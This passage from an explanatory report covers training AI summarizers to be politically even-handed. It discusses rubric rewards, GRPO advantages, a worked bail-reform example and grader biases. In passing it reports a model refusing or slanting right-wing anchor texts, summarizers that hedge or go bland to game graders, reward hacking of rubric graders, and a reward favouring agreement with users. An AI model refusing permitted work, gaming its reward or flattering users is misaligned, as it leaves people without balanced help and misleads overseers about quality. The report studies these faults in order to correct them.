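If the anchors aren't equally slanted, the midpoint shifts and the trained model learns the wrong balance. Phan and colleagues therefore compared four models as anchor writers. Gemini produced usable pairs for 97.6 percent of topics. GPT-5.5 did so for only 44.6 percent, mostly because its left and right anchors were too similar. On 1.9 percent of topics, GPT-5.5 also refused to write the right-wing anchor or slanted it to the left. Equally slanted anchors are easier to get for articles than for topics, because a developer can ask for two slanted summaries of the same article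 and have people from both sides check that they are about equally unfair.

### Correcting a slanted training signal

Sometimes the only available training data are slanted, perhaps because the summaries come from partisan outlets. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest labeling the slant so the model can learn that the slant depends on the label. They created political writing in four styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, labeled each example with its style, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the labeled examples. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, "UNBIASED".

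With this label, the model treated opposed requests even-handedly in 64.8 percent of Anthropic's test pairs, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained on the same writing without labels. To test whether extra text in the prompts was enough to raise the score, Harris and colleagues trained a third model with the labels shuffled at random. It scored 49.4 percent, so the improvement came from the match between label and style.

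Without extra training, the Llama model scored 82.0 percent when told to be unbiased. Training on slanted data without labels had lowered the score by 32 points, and adding correct labels recovered just under half of that loss. The labels are therefore useful only if a developer needs the slanted data for some other reason, such as teaching the model a house style. The grader also came from the same company as the model that wrote the training examples, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a first indication.

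Slant can also come from how a reward weights its criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution into 329 criteria and used a weighted sum of the relevant ones as the reward. They scored liberal and conservative argument separately, which distinguishes a response that develops both cases well from one that develops neither. A single left-right scale can give both responses the same score. Raising the weight on conservative argument and lowering the weight on liberal argument moved three models to the right, even on topics absent from their training.

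This gives developers a way to correct a lean that appears after training, though the same control could create one. Visible weights at least make the choice easy to inspect. One of the fitted rewards favored agreeing with the user, which the constitution discourages, and Gaebler and colleagues could see the faulty weight and reverse it. However, they trained each model on the best of a fixed set of answers, which left little opportunity for training to exploit flaws in the rubric, and full reinforcement learning would allow more.

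The following table lists where each method has evidence behind it.

| Method | What the model learns from | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| NeuS | Expert roundups | News summaries |
| Polarity loss | Roundups and opposed articles | News summaries |
| Event-relation graphs | Roundups and a graph of events | News summaries |
| Character training | A reward for matching written traits | Chat answers, without isolating its effect |
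| Political Consistency Training | A reward for balance and helpfulness | Chat answers |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Slanted writing with labels | Chat answers and arithmetic |
| Reweighted rubric | The answers that score best on a rubric | Chat answers |

### How training goes wrong

A rising score doesn't prove that summaries are becoming more neutral. The model may have learned to hedge, because graders seldom object to hedging. In tests by Phan and colleagues, the older Claude 3 Opus scored 48.6 percent on sentiment consistency, higher than every commercial model in the table above except one that had extra instructions, but only 24.4 percent on helpfulness. Anthropic's system prompt also made Claude Opus 4.7 more consistent and less helpful. Part of that drop in helpfulness comes from how the judge defines it, since the prompt tells Claude to end with opposing views and the judge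 marks down long passages of them. A summarizer that hedges would write more sentences like "The issue remains complex." Stories that nobody disputes are a good test. If the model writes that the reopening of a bridge has drawn mixed reactions, and the article mentions none, it has learned to hedge regardless of the story.

Blandness is harder to spot because a vague summary contains no loaded wording and would do very well on the arousal score. The signs appear across many summaries, which get shorter, name fewer people and state fewer positions. A more direct test is to show readers only the summary and ask who disagrees with whom, and about what. If they can answer from summaries written before training but not from those written afterward, the model has removed the dispute along with the slant.

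A model can also make its wording more neutral while its selection of facts stays one-sided. In tests by Lei and Huang, an older summarizer, BART, had an arousal score of 3.16 and a polarization score of 76.7 when trained on single news articles. When trained on groups of articles, it used more emotional language, with an arousal score of 5.10, but its polarization was lower, at 54.5. A reward based only on wording would have scored the first version higher.

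Whether loaded wording or one-sided selection of information is harder to fix seems to vary by model. *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021) found wording harder to neutralize, but its models were far weaker than current ones, which can replace a loaded verb on request. A summarizer trained today is more likely to leave out one side's information, as in the summary that dropped the columnist's loaded wording but mentioned only the baker's loss. In that case, the wording score would keep improving while the number of one-sided omissions stayed the same.

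All of these faults are easier to catch with measures that aren't part of the reward. Once a measure is included, training can teach the model to exploit its weaknesses, so the measure is no longer an independent check.

### Neutral text over partisan structure

A model that writes neutral text might still be able to write partisan text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for this ability inside Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the base model, trained only to predict text, with the Instruct version, which Meta also trained to follow instructions and match people's preferences.

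The comparison uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. Training it on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress identified the direction in the Instruct model's numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences and measured where each sentence fell along that direction. The scores covered a range of 1.75 in the base model but only 0.40 in the Instruct model. The outputs also differed. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", whereas the Instruct model described the proposal.

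Next, Tam broke the internal numbers down into thousands of features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of text. Five features that responded to recognizable political rhetoric, such as attacks on Joe Biden, were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. When Tam strengthened political features, the base model's text became partisan, but the Instruct model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure in the model but stopped it from affecting the model's writing.

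The experiment supports part of this conclusion. It shows that the Instruct model contains partisan information, because the probe could detect it, and that the model doesn't normally express it. But the probe was trained only on the Instruct version, so the experiment can't show that the structure is unchanged from the base model. "Disconnected" is also too strong. In an earlier study that Tam cites, pushing the same Instruct model along the whole partisan direction produced partisan text and sometimes reversed the model's position. The connection seems weaker than before, but still present.

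The study covers one small model from 2024, which Meta trained on preferences without reinforcement learning. The prompts were sentence openings, not articles to summarize. Researchers haven't looked inside a model after Political Consistency Training, so nobody knows whether that method changes more of the internal structure. Its effects may go beyond word choice. When Phan and colleagues had their model choose between outcomes for different groups, its choices gave more equal weight to people of different races and political views after training.

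A developer shouldn't try to erase the partisan structure altogether, because a summarizer has to recognize partisan language to report a columnist's argument accurately and to detect when its own wording favors one side. But something in the conversation could then bring the partisan writing back. Tam suggests that a model's guess about the user's politics could do this, but didn't test it. A developer can test for this by giving the summarizer the same article after a conversation with a committed opponent of the congestion charge and after one with a committed supporter, and checking whether the two summaries include the same facts.

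## A worked example from three summaries to a reward

The story, summaries and scores in this example are invented. In 2023 a city law ended cash bail, the money an arrested person pays to stay out of jail until trial. This week the city council repealed the law. Council members who supported the repeal said crime had risen under the law, and those who opposed it said crime had fallen. According to police figures, reported crime was 8 percent lower during the law's two years than in the two years before.

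A model reads a news article that contains all of this and writes three summaries:

- **A:** The city council has repealed its revolving-door bail law. Supporters of repeal say crime rose under the law. Police recorded an 8 percent fall.
- **B:** The city council has repealed its 2023 law ending cash bail. Supporters of repeal say crime rose under the law. Opponents of repeal say crime fell under the law.
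- **C:** The city council has repealed its 2023 law ending cash bail. Supporters of repeal say crime rose under the law. Opponents say it fell, and police figures support them: reported crime was 8 percent lower than in the two years before.

C is the best of the three. A presents "revolving-door" as a plain description, though only the law's critics would accept the term. B has no loaded wording and treats the sides identically, but it leaves readers thinking that nobody knows whether crime rose, even though the police had counts of crimes.

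C also avoids saying that the law reduced crime, which would be a separate claim needing different evidence. Research on real bail reforms illustrates the difference. The Council on Criminal Justice (2023), an American think tank, quotes a study of New York in which murder, larceny and vehicle theft rose after bail reform, but the reform's contribution was not significant. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, compared 22 cities that had bail reform with 11 that did not, and found no statistically significant relationship between reform and crime rates. A grader should check the claim that crimes rose after a reform separately from the claim that the reform raised crime, because in New York the first was true but the second had little support.

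### Scoring the summaries

The rubric has three equally weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 1. For wording, a grader deducts points for loaded terms. Coverage uses the score from the discussion of false balance, with a target of half the space for each claim about crime. For acceptance, a left-leaning panel and a right-leaning panel each rate how fair the summary is, and the lower rating is the score.

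The coverage scores come from counting the words on each claim. The opening sentences are left out because they aren't about whether crime rose. A has nine words on the claim that crime rose and six on the claim that it fell, a 60/40 split, which scores 0.9. B has nine words on each and scores 1.0. C has nine words on the rise and 21 on the fall, a 30/70 split, which scores 0.8.

| Summary | Wording | Coverage | Left panel | Right panel | Acceptance | Average |
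|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.77 |

B gets the highest reward by a wide margin. C loses a tenth of a point for wording because "support them" can sound like taking a side, and the right-leaning panel dislikes the figures. The panels can't correct the result, because people who read only B don't know it left anything out.

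Changing the weights wouldn't help either. B scores higher than C on all three criteria, so it wins whatever the weights are.

Changing the coverage target to reflect that the evidence favors one of the claims doesn't by itself put C ahead of B. Suppose the developer sets the target at 30 percent for the claim that crime rose and 70 percent for the claim that it fell. C's coverage score rises to 1.0 and B's drops to 0.8, but B still wins, with an average of 0.87 against C's 0.83, because it keeps its lead on wording and acceptance. Coverage would need about 43 percent of the total weight, instead of a third, before C came out ahead.

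### Adding an accuracy gate

None of the three criteria tests whether a reader would learn what happened to crime. The developer can add this as a gate:

reward = gate × (wording + coverage + acceptance) / 3

Here the gate is 1 if the summary says that recorded crime fell and 0 if it doesn't. A and C pass. B fails, so its reward drops from 0.93 to 0, which leaves C with the highest reward, 0.77.

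Developers already use gates like this for other tasks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images and set the whole reward to zero if an answer failed any essential criterion. *CARE* (2026) does the same with criteria written to block tricks a model might use to raise its score.

### From rewards to training pressure

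The rewards alone don't determine which summaries become more likely. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several summaries of the same article, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each summary's reward. The result is called the advantage. The average here is (0.60 + 0 + 0.77) / 3 = 0.46, so the advantages are

- A: 0.60 − 0.46 = +0.14
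- B: 0 − 0.46 = −0.46
- C: 0.77 − 0.46 = +0.31

A positive advantage makes a summary more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, as Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The size of the advantage determines how strong the effect is. On this story, training makes the model less likely to write B and more likely to write C.

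The push applies to every word of a summary, including words that didn't affect its score. From one story, the model could just as easily learn to state police figures, to use colons or to write longer summaries, since C is the longest of the three. Over thousands of stories, the accidental features should mostly cancel out, and the model should learn to include the record that settles a disputed claim. Length may not, because adding a figure usually takes extra words, so a developer should set a length limit.

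A's positive advantage is a problem because training makes "revolving-door" slightly more likely, even though A had the worst wording and the lowest acceptance. B's zero pulls the average below A's reward. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, point out that GRPO can reinforce a failed answer just because the rest of its group did worse. If the model had written A once and B twice, the average would be 0.20 and A's advantage would be +0.40, which is larger than C's in the original group.

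The problem shrinks as the model improves. Once it has stopped writing summaries like B, a group might contain one A and two Cs. A's advantage would then be −0.11 and each C's would be +0.06. But by then the model may have learned to use loaded terms, which training would have to undo.

Garg and colleagues fix this by never subtracting less than a set threshold from a reward. With a threshold of 0.7, the advantages become −0.10 for A, −0.70 for B and +0.07 for C, so only C becomes more likely. They tested the method on models that judge math and coding answers, which are either correct or not. Summaries have no natural pass mark, so the developer would have to decide how good a summary must be for training to encourage it.

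GRPO also normally divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that this gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards barely differ. Suppose three good summaries of another story score 0.75, 0.77 and 0.79. After the division, the best has an advantage of +1.22, while C's in the bail story is +0.94. A difference of 0.02, which could easily be grader noise, would change the model more than the difference between reporting the crime figures and leaving them out. The paper recommends skipping the division.

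### Changing one choice at a time

The table shows how the advantages change when the developer alters one part of the gated rubric or the training method, or when the grader makes a mistake.

| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated rubric | +0.14 | −0.46 | +0.31 |
| Coverage target of 30/70 | +0.08 | −0.46 | +0.38 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | −0.10 | −0.70 | +0.07 |
| One pooled panel, three quarters right-leaning | +0.20 | −0.50 | +0.29 |
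| Grader misses B's omission | −0.17 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The evidence-weighted target couldn't fix the rubric on its own, but with the gate in place it widens C's lead over A, because A gives more space to the weaker claim.

In the pooled version, the developer averages everyone's ratings instead of taking the lower of the two panels' ratings, and three quarters of the raters lean right. A's acceptance rises from 0.4 to 0.70, slightly above C's 0.68. C stays ahead overall because of its wording score, but its lead over A falls from 0.17 to 0.09. A pooled average can also hide which side a change affects. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested news that a language model had reworded to reduce bias, and most of the change in perceived bias came from conservatives.

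The grader's mistake does much more damage. If one wrong answer lets B through the gate, B gets the highest reward in the group, and training makes B more likely instead of less. C's reward then happens to equal the group average, so the model learns nothing from C.

### How often graders miss an omission

Such mistakes are common. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave language models a transcript of a medical consultation and two notes that were identical except that one contained an error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, depending on how the researchers set up the grader. When the error was an omission, they scored the flawed note lower in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

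Rewording the instructions and having the models vote didn't make them reliable. It helped to list the facts in the transcript first and then check the note for each one, but the two methods that did this still caught only 36.9 and 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions.

If a grader caught omissions like B's 36.9 percent of the time, B's average advantage would be −0.06 instead of −0.46. At 24.6 percent, it would be +0.01, so the gate would no longer discourage B. The medical task is harder, though, because the grader has to identify which of dozens of facts is missing. In the bail story, the developer can name the fact in the gate by asking, "Does the summary say that recorded crime fell?"

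Naming the fact doesn't completely solve the problem. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took answers to medical questions that had earned credit for a specific requirement, deleted everything that met the requirement, and had the answers graded again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the requirement 82.0 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 percent.

B invites this error because it reports that opponents say crime fell, and a careless grader could accept that as a statement that crime fell. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined about 53,000 wrongly awarded credits in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In about a third, the grader had treated something absent or only implied as stated in the answer.

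A stronger grader helps. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, the share of newly earned credits that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. When the larger GPT-OSS-120B graded them, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

Developers can run Fan and Yoon's deletion test on their own gate. If they cut the police figures from C, its last sentence becomes "Opponents say it fell." A grader that still passes the summary isn't ready to use in training.

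### Swapping the outlet's name

Before training, the developer should also have the grader score C with the article credited to Fox News, then the BBC, then HuffPost. Only the credited outlet changes, so the score should stay the same. Deleting the outlet's name is sensible but may not be enough, because the name can remain in a phrase such as "told Fox News" or in a file name.

Changing the name in a document's filename can change the score a model gives its writing. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, using filenames that differed only in the name, such as "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_Claude". The typical effect was 0.1 to 0.2 points, but for one document Claude's average scores differed by as much as 0.85. A difference of 0.85 would be 0.085 on the bail rubric's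 scale, about half of C's lead over A.

Averages can hide these effects. Gemini rated documents labeled "Chen" only 0.05 points lower on average than those labeled "Sergey", but it rated one document 0.24 higher and another 0.35 lower. A developer should therefore check the change for each story as well as the average.

The test should include outlets whose politics don't fit the summary. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 ratings of how far four models agreed with short political and social statements. DeepSeek's model gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 percent agreement when the prompt attributed it to "a person", and zero when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the Chinese government's position.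 *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) suggests that models may be reacting to a mismatch between the speaker and the position. A grader with this bias might mark C down if a conservative outlet had reported the fall in crime, but not if a liberal one had.

Not every study finds that labels affect models. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models rated comments on news stories, and some of the comments contained a logical fallacy. The models' ratings barely changed with the stated author. People rated the logic of the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when told that a human had written them, but 2.40 when told nothing about the author. The comments were about fairly neutral subjects, so the models might respond differently to political ones. The human result is a good reason to hide the source from the panels as well as the grader.

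### Mirroring the story's politics

In the bail story, the figures contradict a claim that conservatives usually make. The developer should check that the rubric works equally well when the figures contradict progressives. To do this, the developer can change one word in C, from "ending cash bail" to "requiring cash bail", and change the article to match. In the new story, progressives support the repeal and say crime rose under the law, while police figures again show a fall. The mirrored version of A could call the law the city's "mass-jailing bail law".

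The grader should give the mirrored summaries the same wording scores, coverage scores and gate results. Differences are quite possible. In an experiment that Hoxha and Qirici cite, models' tone ratings depended on which politician was named.

The panels' ratings should swap, with the left-leaning panel now rating C lower. If that panel gives C 0.4, compared with the 0.6 the right-leaning panel gave the original, C's reward falls from 0.77 to 0.70. Training would then push the model less strongly to report figures that embarrass progressives. That difference comes from the raters, so fixing the grader wouldn't remove it.

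A second version keeps the politics the same but changes the fact. Fan and Yoon pair each training prompt with a copy that differs in one relevant detail, and each copy has its own rubric. If the article said crime rose by 8 percent, C would be false and should fail the gate. A grader that still passes C has learned to look for the word "fell" without checking the article.

### Reading the top-scoring summaries

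The last check is to have the model write a few hundred summaries, sort them by reward and read the highest-scoring ones, because a summary can score well and still have serious faults. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with the stronger grader, then had a panel of leading models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight had gone to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid.

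For the bail story, the top of the list might include this summary:

- **D:** The city council has repealed its 2023 law ending cash bail. Supporters of repeal say crime rose under the law. Opponents cite police figures showing an 8 percent fall.

D passes the gate because it reports the figures. It gives each claim nine words, so with equal target shares it scores 1.0 for coverage. If it also scores 1.0 for wording and 0.7 for acceptance, its reward is 0.90, above C's 0.77. With the 30/70 target, D and C tie at 0.83.

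D is a decent summary, and some editors would prefer it because it is shorter. But "opponents cite" makes a police count sound like one side's talking point, and a reader who distrusts the opponents may dismiss it. The developer has to decide whether the phrase is fair attribution or plays down the evidence. If it plays down the evidence, the wording criterion should require the summary to state official figures directly, as A does with "Police recorded an 8 percent fall."
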